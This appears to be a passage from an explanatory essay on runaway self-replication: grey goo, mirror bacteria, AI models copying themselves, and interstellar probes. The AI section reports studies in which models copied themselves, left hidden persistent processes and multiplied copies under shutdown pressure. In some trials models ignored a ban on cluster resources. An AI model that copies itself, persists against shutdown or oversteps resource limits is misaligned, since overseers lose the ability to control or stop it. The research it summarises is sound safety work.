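| 38 hours | 138 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | more than the Earth |

The last row is impossible, and Drexler pointed out that his imagined replicators would use up their bottle of chemicals long before reaching it. But he also warned that tough replicators able to feed on living things might destroy the biosphere within days, a scenario that came to be called grey goo.

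### What would stop the growth

Robert Freitas, who then worked for a nanotechnology company, examined the scenario in detail in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He assumed a simpler machine than Drexler's. It had about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them down, such machines could turn the carbon in all living things into copies of themselves in about 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours.

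Self-replicating machines would first have to reach living things. If an accident released them from a single laboratory, they would need about a month to spread around the Earth on the wind, compared with about 40 minutes if an attacker released them from a million evenly spaced points.

The machines would also need the right materials. Living matter is about 23% carbon by weight, while the Earth's crust is only about 0.03% carbon and contains very little usable energy, which is why Freitas was mainly worried about machines that consume living things. But the designs engineers had sketched by 2000 contained much more sulphur than living things do. Collecting enough sulphur could make copying take up to 41 times as long, unless designers found a way to use less.

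Energy is also scarce. A kilogram of living matter yields roughly 10 megajoules. At the efficiency Freitas considered likely, turning its carbon into machinery would take about 23 megajoules, so the machines might be unable to convert everything. Sunlight could make up the difference, but it would take at least ten sunny days to deliver as much energy as there is in the living matter on the same patch of ground.

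The strictest limit is waste heat. As the Earth gets warmer it radiates more heat into space, and the machines cannot release heat faster than the planet radiates it without raising the temperature further. Freitas calculated the shortest time in which the machines could complete their last doubling without exceeding a temperature T as

E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

Here E is the heat the machines release in that doubling, R is the Earth's radius, S is the heat arriving from the Sun, ε is the surface's ability to radiate, and σ is a physical constant. The result depends heavily on how much heat the machines release per kilogram they build.

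| Warming | Last doubling at 100 megajoules per kilogram | Last doubling at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 92°C, when water boils | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas thought the middle column much more likely because he knew of no design that could approach the efficiency in the last column. He chose 4°C because he considered it close to the smallest warming that climate monitoring would detect immediately. Faster machines would be hotter and easier to find.

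His 20 months may be too long, though. It corresponds to the heat from building machines that weigh as much as all living things, but elsewhere he limits their mass to that of the carbon in living things, which is 23% as much. With the lower mass, the last doubling could take between four and five months and cause the same warming.

Heat would not slow the early growth. In one of Freitas's examples, where the machines warm the Earth by 19°C, heat starts to limit their growth only when they weigh 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of all living matter. Starting from one machine, reaching that weight requires about 95 doublings, which could take less than three hours if the machines were already spread out. The remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months. People would have months to respond, but they would have to destroy tens of millions of tonnes of machines that were still multiplying.

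Freitas therefore recommended watching for hot spots with infrared satellites and regularly sampling soil, sea and air for the machines. Machines that grew slowly enough to escape the satellites would need many years to consume living matter, and new plant growth would replace some of it. The hardest case is a dust of airborne machines that grow using sunlight and carbon dioxide. They might need only three and a half hours to go from blocking 1% of sunlight, which instruments could detect, to blocking nearly all of it. Dust monitors might find them much earlier if they could distinguish the machines from ordinary dust.

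Freitas concluded that careful monitoring could detect every scenario he had examined early enough for people to respond. But the defences they would need do not exist. In their later book, Freitas and Merkle say such defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. The computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in *Wired* in 2000 that a defensive shield of tiny machines might attack the biosphere. Freitas partly answered this objection by proposing defensive machines that cannot replicate, so that a faulty batch could not grow.

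### Factories instead of free-living machines

In their 2004 paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that making useful things does not require free-living replicators. They proposed a factory in which tiny machines, fixed in place, make small parts and larger machines join those parts. The factory could build a second one on command, so production could still grow exponentially. But it could not move about, run on natural materials or gradually mutate, and it would stop if people stopped supplying it.

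A related safeguard is to leave von Neumann's description out of the machine. In the broadcast architecture, which Freitas lists among the safer methods, a central computer sends instructions to many small builders. The builders do not store the instructions, so they cannot copy them, and they stop building when the signal stops.

Drexler's early designs had looked like artificial cells, and many took the paper as a retreat from his warning. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented it as an answer to excessive fears. But Phoenix and Drexler still thought someone could build a runaway replicator on purpose, though with great difficulty and little to gain, and that governments should prohibit it. They were more worried about weapons, which would be easier to build and would attract more money. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey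 gooed'*, complained that talk of grey goo had drawn attention away from this kind of strategic competition.

*Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to an internet mailing list, similarly predicts that the first dangerous products of nanotechnology will be better fighter jets and then large numbers of nuclear weapons. People would have to survive those before facing replicators, so nanotechnology might not be safe even if Freitas was right about everything.

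Phoenix and Drexler argue convincingly that an industrial accident is unlikely, since a manufacturer would have to give its machines abilities that it had no use for. This argument is weaker for people who want to cause damage, since people write computer worms even though worms have little commercial use. The difficulty of building such a machine probably offers more protection. One person can write a worm, but a large, skilled team would need many years to build a machine that could live on its own in nature.

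### Mirror bacteria

Bacteria can feed themselves, spread and evolve without anyone's help. They have not overrun the Earth, partly because other organisms kill them about as fast as they multiply. In December 2024 the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala and colleagues warned in *Science* that other organisms might not keep mirror bacteria in check this way. Nobody has made such bacteria, and the scientists thought doing so would take at least a decade. Some of them, including Adamala, had earlier worked towards making mirror cells.

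Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Its molecules would interact normally with one another but would often not fit those of ordinary organisms.

Immune systems depend on this fit. They recognise many bacteria by the shape of their molecules, and they must cut up bacterial proteins to respond fully. Adamala and colleagues argued that both steps could fail against mirror bacteria, which might then multiply in people, animals and plants without much resistance. In soil and water, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not reproduce inside mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could cause enormous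 harm without producing a poison or being adapted to attack anyone.

One objection is that mirror bacteria would starve, because most food has the wrong handedness for them. Adamala and colleagues replied that some nutrients have no handedness, so mirror bacteria might find enough food to grow slowly. Slow growth could be sufficient if hardly anything killed them. Suppose ordinary bacteria divide once a day and lose half their number each day to viruses and predators, so their population stays level. Mirror bacteria that divided only once every ten days, with no losses, would increase a thousandfold in a hundred days.

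Other objections concern the body's ability to resist mirror bacteria. Skin and other physical barriers do not depend on handedness, some immune defences might still work, and bacteria that are not adapted to living in a host often do badly there. These factors may well reduce the danger, but bacteria that are harmless to most people can kill those with severe immune deficiencies, and mirror bacteria might put everyone in a similar position.

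The evidence comes mostly from experiments on separate molecules and from what biologists know about ordinary bacteria. The most direct test would be to make a mirror bacterium, which is what the scientists want to prevent. Their case for restraint does not require certainty, because people could not recall a bacterium that had spread through soil and sea, and a ban would have few drawbacks today.

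A wider ban might block useful research. Single mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and some could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and colleagues wanted research on these molecules to continue, but asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to fund that work, unless strong evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. Researchers still disagree about how close to a living mirror cell they can safely get.

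Scientists discussed possible limits at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life. The recommendation is not legally binding. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* noted that there was still no international plan for dealing with the risk. Even so, scientists warned about mirror bacteria before anyone had made them, a much earlier stage than with CFCs.

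### AI models that copy themselves

An AI model is a computer file, so a copy needs only a computer that can store and run it. The danger depends on whether a model can copy itself, whether it would do so without being told to, and whether the copies could survive outside a test.

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight models could perform five tasks when told to, working alone on an isolated computer system. Each model had to copy its own program, start a new process, leave a hidden process running, schedule a program to restart regularly, and copy its program to a neighbouring container, a separate compartment that behaves like another computer. The models passed 26 of the 40 tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.5 passed all five, while GPT-5 and three Claude models passed two each.

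SOCK grades tasks from 0 to 5 for how far a copy spreads and, separately, for how well it persists. The best results were at level 2 on both scales, but no task went higher, so the results do not show the limit of the models' ability. The overall score is a poor guide to ability because it rewards speed, stealth and economy as well as success. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed every task but got the lowest score, 7.58, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed only two and tied for the highest, 52.76.

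Most of these models also did not fully copy themselves. The test computers had about a gigabyte of disk space, far too little for a leading model. The models copied the small program that connects to the model, and the copy would stop working if the company cut off access. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave another demonstration of AI agents copying themselves in a controlled setting.

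Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether models make copies without being instructed to. They put 21 models in charge of an online service running on a cluster of computers and ran ten trials per model in each of two situations. In the first, the service was overloaded and the model had to get it back to normal. In the second, an automatic process was shutting down copies of the service, and the model had to keep it available. The researchers counted how often each model made at least one copy and how often it made more than it needed.

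| Model | Overload: made a copy | Overload: made too many | Shutdowns: made a copy | Shutdowns: made too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B were equally successful at copying themselves in the first situation, but only Qwen made too many copies. Zhang and colleagues rightly conclude that ability is a poor guide to risk. In the second situation Qwen was the more restrained model, so restraint in one task does not guarantee restraint in another. Puzzlingly, the study reports that Qwen made a copy in 80% of the second set of trials but gives its total number of copies as zero. The two measures may count different things.

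The models were probably not trying to survive. Adding copies is the normal way to keep a busy service running, and their instructions were to keep the service uninterrupted. Making too many copies may have been carelessness. The commercial models also ran on their companies' computers, so their copies, like those in SOCK, did not include the model itself.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a survival motive more directly by forbidding models to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, and o4-mini made them in two of ten trials, down from nine. Claude Sonnet 4 still made them in every trial, according to the results table, although the researchers write that the Claude models complied. When they added a warning that a failed model would be shut down and replaced, o4-mini made copies in three trials rather than two. The researchers see a worrying disregard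 for constraints when survival is at stake, but a difference of one trial could easily be chance.

Neither study tested whether copies could survive for long. A model that escaped would need powerful computers, a way to pay for them or take them over, and a way to avoid the people looking for it. SOCK did not test whether models could get money and computing power, because this was too complicated to simulate. Computer owners barely noticed the Conficker worm, but they would probably notice a large language model, because it would use so much computing power. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much more capable, so today's AI may be able to do more than the results show.

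### Whether copied models would evolve

If copies of a model can change from one generation to the next, the original's behaviour becomes a poor guide to how its descendants will behave. A model that spreads only through exact copies of its weights, the numbers that determine what it does, cannot evolve. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, looked for ways models might reproduce with variation.

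The first method follows von Neumann's design. A short text serves as the description. When the computer runs this text as a program, it trains a new, very small language model to write out the same text. Any mistakes the new model makes are mutations. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mistake in the others was fatal. Hintze then added about a thousand characters that the program ignores. A mutant survived in which "ever" had become "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the change. The change was harmless for the same reason that a change to von Neumann's drill would be.

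Hintze next had 100 models compete, each with the same computing budget B. A model that used C of it for its own training could produce (B − C)/R offspring, rounded down, where R was the computing needed for each. The first model had a budget of 40, used 15.6 for training and needed 1 per offspring, so it could have 24. Only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies, but after 16 generations the share was 92%, almost entirely because of two mutations.

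An earlier attempt had failed because it selected models for how quickly they could reproduce, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant that hardly trained itself took 99 of the 100 places as a parent, and with nobody there to correct the selection, the whole population died out in the next generation.

In longer experiments, models kept what selection rewarded and gradually lost other things. One lineage took 107 steps to learn to play a simple block-catching game perfectly. Another started with 100 facts that had no effect on its survival, and after 300 steps it could answer only 84 of the questions about them. Concern for people might fade in the same way if it made no difference to which models reproduced. But these models were tiny, and the facts were separate lines of text. In a large model, concern for people may be closely connected to other things the model has learned.

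Hintze also tried using the weights themselves as the description. Each model wrote a program that copied its weights and made small random changes to them. At the highest mutation rate, most of 100 populations died out as harmful changes accumulated. Twelve survived because a mutation disabled the line of the program that made the changes. Models with this mutation made perfect copies of themselves, and they took over because none of their offspring had harmful mutations.

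A language model can therefore reduce its mutation rate to zero, which no living thing can do. That would prevent it from evolving into something more dangerous, but people also could not rely on accumulated errors to destroy it. It could still spread, as the Slammer worm did without evolving.

The computation needed for training is a further obstacle for large models. Training from scratch takes about 6ND calculations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model learns from. Even Qwen3-0.6B, which is very small by current standards, has 600 million weights and learned from 36 trillion tokens, which comes to about 10²³ calculations. It is cheaper for the parent to write text and train its child on it. Hintze tried this with 2 billion tokens, which took about two days on a rented chip and cost $100 to $200.

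The child made an almost perfect copy of the description of how to reproduce, but it acquired much less of its parent's knowledge. On a set of standard tests, it kept only about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing. More training would help, though the best-fitting curve levels off at about 41%. A straight line fits equally well, so the true limit is uncertain. Training 100 better children, on 10 billion tokens each, would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. The smallest model that wrote a working self-replicating program was 45 times larger than Qwen3-0.6B, so models that take little compute to reproduce in this way cannot yet design the process themselves.

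This training cost hinders evolution but not spreading, because a finished model can be copied without further training. Hintze suggests that a model could avoid most of the cost by copying its weights exactly and then training the copy a little further on material that it inherits and alters. Other researchers have developed parts of this method, but Hintze knows of nobody who has combined them. A model that reproduced this way could choose what its successor learned, so it would not have to wait for a beneficial random error.

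## Self-replicating space probes and their apparent absence

A self-replicating space probe would make its copies around other stars, where nobody would be present to notice if something went wrong. This might happen millions of years after its launch, when its makers could be extinct. The probe could also operate without regard for any living things it encountered. Nobody has built such a probe, but scientists have argued for more than forty years about why none seems to have reached the solar system.

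### Tipler's argument

The American physicist Frank Tipler imagined a probe that flies to a nearby star, mines an asteroid or small moon, and builds copies of itself, which then leave for other stars. The descendants of a single probe could eventually reach every star in the galaxy. In *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, Tipler (1980) argued that this would take so little time, compared with the age of the galaxy, that probes should already be here if anyone had ever sent them. He concluded that nobody had, because no other intelligent beings exist.

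The time self-replicating probes would need to spread across the galaxy depends more on the distance they must travel than on the number of copies needed. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, assumes that stars are five light years apart, that probes travel at 1% of the speed of light, and that building a copy takes 500 years. Each step then takes 1,000 years. After 37 doublings there could be about 137 billion probes, roughly one for every star in the galaxy, but none could have travelled more than 185 light years in those 37,000 years. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out that nothing can multiply exponentially for ever, because each copy takes up space. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so crossing it would take 20,000 steps, or 20 million years. That is still less than half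 a per cent of the age of the Earth. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, cites earlier estimates of 4 million to 300 million years.

Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, simulated the exploration of 200,000 stars. The probes' top speed under their own power was about 0.003% of the speed of light, roughly the speed of the Voyager 1 spacecraft. A single powered probe needed about ten billion years to visit every star, while probes that copied themselves needed five to ten million years. Probes that also gained speed by swinging past moving stars finished in about a million years.

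From these results, Nicholson and Forgan roughly estimate that exploring the whole galaxy would take 100 million years with powered flight and 10 million with slingshots. The first figure seems too low, because at Voyager's speed even a straight flight across the galaxy takes more than three billion years. The second is consistent with the slingshot probes' top speed of about 1% of light speed. The simulation also assumes that every copy is perfect and that each probe always has current information about where all the others are going.

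Wiley estimates how many probes should be in the solar system today by multiplying the number of societies that have ever arisen in the galaxy (including colonies), the share of them that launch probes, the number of missions each of those launches, and the share of the galaxy a mission reaches. His lowest values (100,000 societies, a tenth, one mission and a hundredth) give 100 probes, and his highest give 100 billion. Even the low estimate requires a great many societies. With only ten, and the other low values unchanged, the result is a hundredth of a probe.

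### Sagan and Newman's reply

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that no prudent civilisation would build such machines. A copying error might produce a probe that exceeded the limits on its reproduction, and its descendants could turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, gives their figures as about 150 generations and 10⁴⁷ probes. Science Frontiers' *Don't build von neumann machines* (1982) reports a similar, earlier warning from readers of *Physics Today* that radiation could alter the machines' programs and objectives, and that the machines might come to treat people as competitors.

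If Sagan and Newman are right, probes are absent because every other civilisation has recognised that they could replicate out of control and has chosen not to build them. But this explanation requires every civilisation to maintain that restraint for as long as it exists. Forgan (2019) objects in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* that civilisations are not united, and that with advanced enough technology a few individuals could launch a probe illegally.

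Sagan and Newman gave a partial answer, which the economist Hanson (1998) quotes in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. They thought aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves with their own weapons, so nearly all long-lived civilisations would be peaceful. But a peaceful civilisation might still want to explore, and might believe it could make self-replication safe.

### Whether the original goal would survive copying

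Suppose each new copy of a probe has a one-in-a-million chance of an error in the instructions that set its goal. After 37 doublings, the longest line of descent contains 37 copies, and the chance that all of them are intact is 99.996%. But the probes have made about 137 billion copies, so about 137,000 of those start with a new error.

Probes also pass copying errors to their descendants. About half of the new errors occur in the last doubling, so each has affected only one probe so far, whereas an error in the first copy would affect half of all the probes. On average, about 2.5 million probes would have altered instructions.

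Crossing the galaxy in short hops would require many more generations of probes in each line of descent. If there were still only one probe for each star, the total number of new errors would stay the same, but each line would have more chances to go wrong.

| Chance of an error in each copy | New errors in 137 billion copies | Chance that 37 copies in a row are intact | Chance that 20,000 in a row are intact |
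|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 137 million | 96% | practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 137,000 | 99.996% | 98% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.14 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Even if almost every probe worked as intended, a designer would therefore still have to expect thousands that did not. Many errors would be harmless, like the altered drill in von Neumann's machine, and many others would leave a probe unable to reproduce. The dangerous errors would remove a limit on copying without damaging the ability to copy. If one error in 10,000 did this, the one-in-a-million error rate would still produce about 14 dangerous probes, each of which could start a growing population.

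Tipler had anticipated the problem. He argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and design a probe so that a faulty copy never works. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough. A checksum is a number calculated from a set of instructions, and it almost always changes if the instructions do. A random error has about one chance in 18 billion billion of getting past a 64-bit checksum, so a working check would almost certainly catch all 137,000. The check would not help if the checking equipment itself failed, or if the makers had chosen a bad goal, since the probes would copy that goal correctly.

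Wiley also compares the probes with the human body, whose cells divide about 10,000 trillion times in a lifetime, roughly 100,000 times the number of copies needed to fill the galaxy. Since many people never get cancer, he estimates that the risk of a cancer-like probe is about 100,000 times smaller than one person's risk of cancer, even without good engineering. Nicholson and Forgan reject this comparison because a single probe would probably have many parts that each correspond to a cell. If it had more than 100,000 such parts, the advantage Wiley calculates would disappear. They still agree with him that fear of mutation would not stop every civilisation from building probes.

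Wiley also argues that an advanced probe would be at least as intelligent as a person, so it would recognise a dangerous offspring. He suggests that if we cannot imagine a group of wise human explorers turning into a cancer, we should not expect it of probes. But this assumes that the probes would be wise as well as clever, and according to the orthogonality thesis, a clever probe might not care what its offspring did.

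Intelligence could even make a probe less likely to keep its original goal. Wiley calls it absurd to assume that colonies would always keep the same attitude to expansion, because beliefs and values change. A probe able to judge its offspring might similarly reconsider its mission, and a checksum would not detect this if the stored instructions stayed the same. By contrast, Tipler assumes in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) that an intelligent species will spread beyond its planet and never stop expanding.

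### Copies that slowly get worse

A self-replicating probe with perfect instructions can still build a flawed copy. A worn lathe makes slightly inaccurate parts, and a new lathe built from those parts may be even less accurate. Kowald, who studies ageing, argues that this kind of decline could stop the probes long before they crossed the galaxy, even if their software never changed.

The idea of an error catastrophe comes from biology. Cells make proteins with structures called ribosomes, which themselves contain proteins, so a faulty ribosome can help make worse ribosomes. If ribosomes are accurate enough, as they normally are in living cells, the error rate settles at a stable level. In an error catastrophe, accuracy is below a critical level and errors build up until the cell can no longer make working proteins.

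Kowald illustrates it with a deliberately simple model, in which the condition of a probe after n generations is

S(n) = qⁿ

and the time it needs to build a copy is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

Here each copy keeps a share q of its parent's condition, S_d is the condition at which copying becomes impossible, and k sets the overall speed. He sets q at 0.95, a 5% loss in each generation, and S_d at 0.1. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take 114,000. After about 45 generations they can no longer reproduce, and their spread stops about 225 light years from home.

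The distance depends heavily on the 5% loss, which is only an assumption. Using the same equations with smaller losses gives very different results.

| Loss in each generation | Generations before copying stops | Distance reached |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 45 | 225 light years |
| 1% | about 230 | 1,150 light years |
| 0.1% | about 2,300 | 11,500 light years |
| 0.01% | about 23,000 | more than the width of the galaxy |

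Kowald accepts that engineers could build probes accurate enough to avoid the catastrophe altogether, but he thinks they would have no reason to. He assumes that builders have finite lives and finite resources. Even with perfect copying, probes would take 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away, so builders would care mainly about nearer stars. They would prefer a probe that copied itself quickly and used few resources, and they would discount the distant future too heavily to devote more resources to a better one.

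This may well be true of most builders, but Tipler's argument needs only one exception. A civilisation of very long-lived machines might be more patient, as might people who wanted to leave something that would outlast them. Selection could also favour accurate copying, since lines of probes that copied themselves more accurately would keep spreading after the rest had broken down. Some of Hintze's self-copying models survived in a similar way, after a mutation stopped further mutations.

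Ellery, an engineer who works on self-replicating machines, replies that error-correcting codes would keep the instructions intact, and that precise measurement and calibration would keep the parts accurate. Calibration is the better answer to Kowald, because his model does not involve damaged software. If a probe checked each part against something that never wears out, such as the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, it would not have to pass its own wear on to its copies. The reply is convincing in principle, but nobody has built a machine that can make all its own parts, so nobody knows how hard it would be to do this 20,000 times in a row.

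Ellery also suggests limiting the number of generations, much as human cells can divide only a limited number of times. It would be difficult to find a limit that prevents runaway growth but still lets the probes explore the galaxy. With hops of five light years, a limit of 37 generations would keep the probes within 185 light years of home but still allow as many as 137 billion of them. A limit of 20,000 would let them cross the galaxy but would hardly restrict their numbers.

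### Probes that feed on other probes

A finished probe contains refined materials and working parts, so it might be easier for another probe to use than an asteroid. In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that some probes could mutate into predators that consumed the others. These predators might keep the number of probes low enough to explain why people have not seen any.

Wiley doubts that predators could stop all the original probes. Those probes would be spreading outwards at full speed, so predators that appeared on one side of the home star could not catch the ones leaving on the other. The predators might block access to the region beyond them, which he calls a "predator shadow", but probes from other civilisations could still reach it.

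Forgan tested the idea on a network of 500 stars with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to study animals and their prey. For a single star, leaving out travel to and from other stars, his equations are

dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

dP/dt = cRP − mP

where R is the number of original probes and P the number of predators, both in thousands. The original probes multiply at rate b until they approach K, the most that local resources can support. The other three numbers set how fast predators consume them (d), multiply (c) and die (m).

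The number of predators is steady when R = m/c. With the values in Forgan's main example, that leaves 1,000 original probes around each star, 95% fewer than the 20,000 there would be without predators. There would still be about half a million original probes around the 500 stars. He concludes that predators would not reduce the population enough to explain why people see no probes.

These predators die out if they have no other probes to consume. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, consider this unrealistic because a mutant could probably still mine asteroids. When they allow predators to use both probes and asteroids for material, the original probes die out and the predators multiply about as fast as the originals would have. Further mutations could then produce new predators that replace the old ones. The probes would keep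 copying themselves but would no longer serve their makers' goal of exploration.

Chen and colleagues also warn against designing probes to stop gathering resources when they no longer recognise the original probes as their own kind. If one mechanism controlled both gathering and recognition, a single mutation could produce predators that lived only on original probes, and the population might then stop growing exponentially. They treat this as a disadvantage because they want the probes to spread, but someone more worried about runaway growth might choose the design for that reason.

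### Competition for new stars

Probes could also lose their makers' goals without attacking one another. Hanson argues that if a wave of colonisation continues long enough, the colonists at its front will be those that spread fastest, whatever their makers wanted.

Suppose that one kind of probe spends 500 years studying each star before it starts building, and another kind starts at once. With the travel and building times assumed earlier, the slower kind advances five light years every 1,500 years and the faster kind every 1,000. If the first probe to reach a star keeps it, the faster probes will soon occupy every new star before the slower ones arrive. The faster kind could arise without anyone designing it, through a copying error that deletes the instruction to study. Even one of the 137,000 errors might therefore determine what most later probes do.

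In Hanson's model, competition at the front becomes so severe that on average only one of the "seeds" a colony launches founds a new colony. Colonists that used their resources for anything except reaching new stars would fall behind.

His conclusion holds only if colonists' values differ or can change, colonies are free to act on those values, and nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star. If Tipler and Wiley are right about error checking, copies of a single probe might never differ enough for selection to have an effect, but probes from several makers could still compete.

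*Space races* points out that the short journeys in Hanson's model allow many generations of selection, whereas probes that travelled directly to distant places would go through few generations and might behave differently. Hanson (2008) says the outcome also depends on how strongly the colonists coordinate. If they could agree on rules and enforce them, the fastest would not necessarily win.

### What the absence of probes can show

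A single quiet probe could be in the solar system without anyone knowing. Kowald notes that the Dawn spacecraft found no sign of a probe when it visited Vesta and Ceres, the two largest objects in the asteroid belt, but spacecraft have not visited most of the solar system. Ellery thinks that even traces of mining on asteroids would be hard to distinguish from the effects of natural processes. In *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985), Freitas calls it a "sophism" to argue that extraterrestrials cannot exist because people have seen no evidence of their visits.

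Runaway probes would be much easier to detect, since they would have consumed the asteroids and perhaps the Earth. Yet people could not have evolved here if such probes had destroyed the Earth first, so its survival is poor evidence about how often this happens elsewhere. Other stars provide better evidence, and astronomers have searched for the waste heat from vast fleets of solar collectors, like the one Yudkowsky imagined around the Sun. According to Ellery, they have found no such fleets around stars and no galaxy full of them.

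That evidence is open to dispute, because the fastest colonists in Hanson's model would move on quickly and leave few others behind. A region they had passed through could look almost untouched and contain large unused resources. Hanson does expect some signs, such as a shortage of the resources that allow the fastest growth, waste from the colonists' activities, and a distant front where colonisation is still under way.

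Probes might also fail before reaching us. Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, argues that they would face repeated dangers and that few would survive them all, so it is "by no means a given" that people should have seen any. However, probes can multiply between disasters. If a disaster destroyed 99% of them, the survivors could restore their numbers in seven doublings.

Self-replicating probes may be absent because no one has ever existed to build them. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) infers from the apparent emptiness of nearby space that dead matter almost never gives rise to lasting life that spreads between the stars. At least one step in that process must be very unlikely, but the emptiness does not show which one. If life hardly ever begins, the absence of probes is not evidence of how they would behave if someone built them.

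How much anyone should infer from the absence can be put as a formula. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that runaway probes are possible. Let c be the chance that, if they are possible, somebody would have released them early enough and near enough for people to see the effects by now. Seeing nothing then reduces the 50% to

(1 − c) / (2 − c)

If c is 90%, because civilisations are common and careless, the result is about 9%. If c is 10%, it is about 47%. The value of c is lower if civilisations are rare, if their probes fail, or if people have overlooked the signs. Sagan and Newman's explanation also lowers c, because civilisations that understood the danger would be less likely to build the probes. Since nobody has a good estimate of c, the absence of probes is weak evidence about whether runaway replicators are possible.
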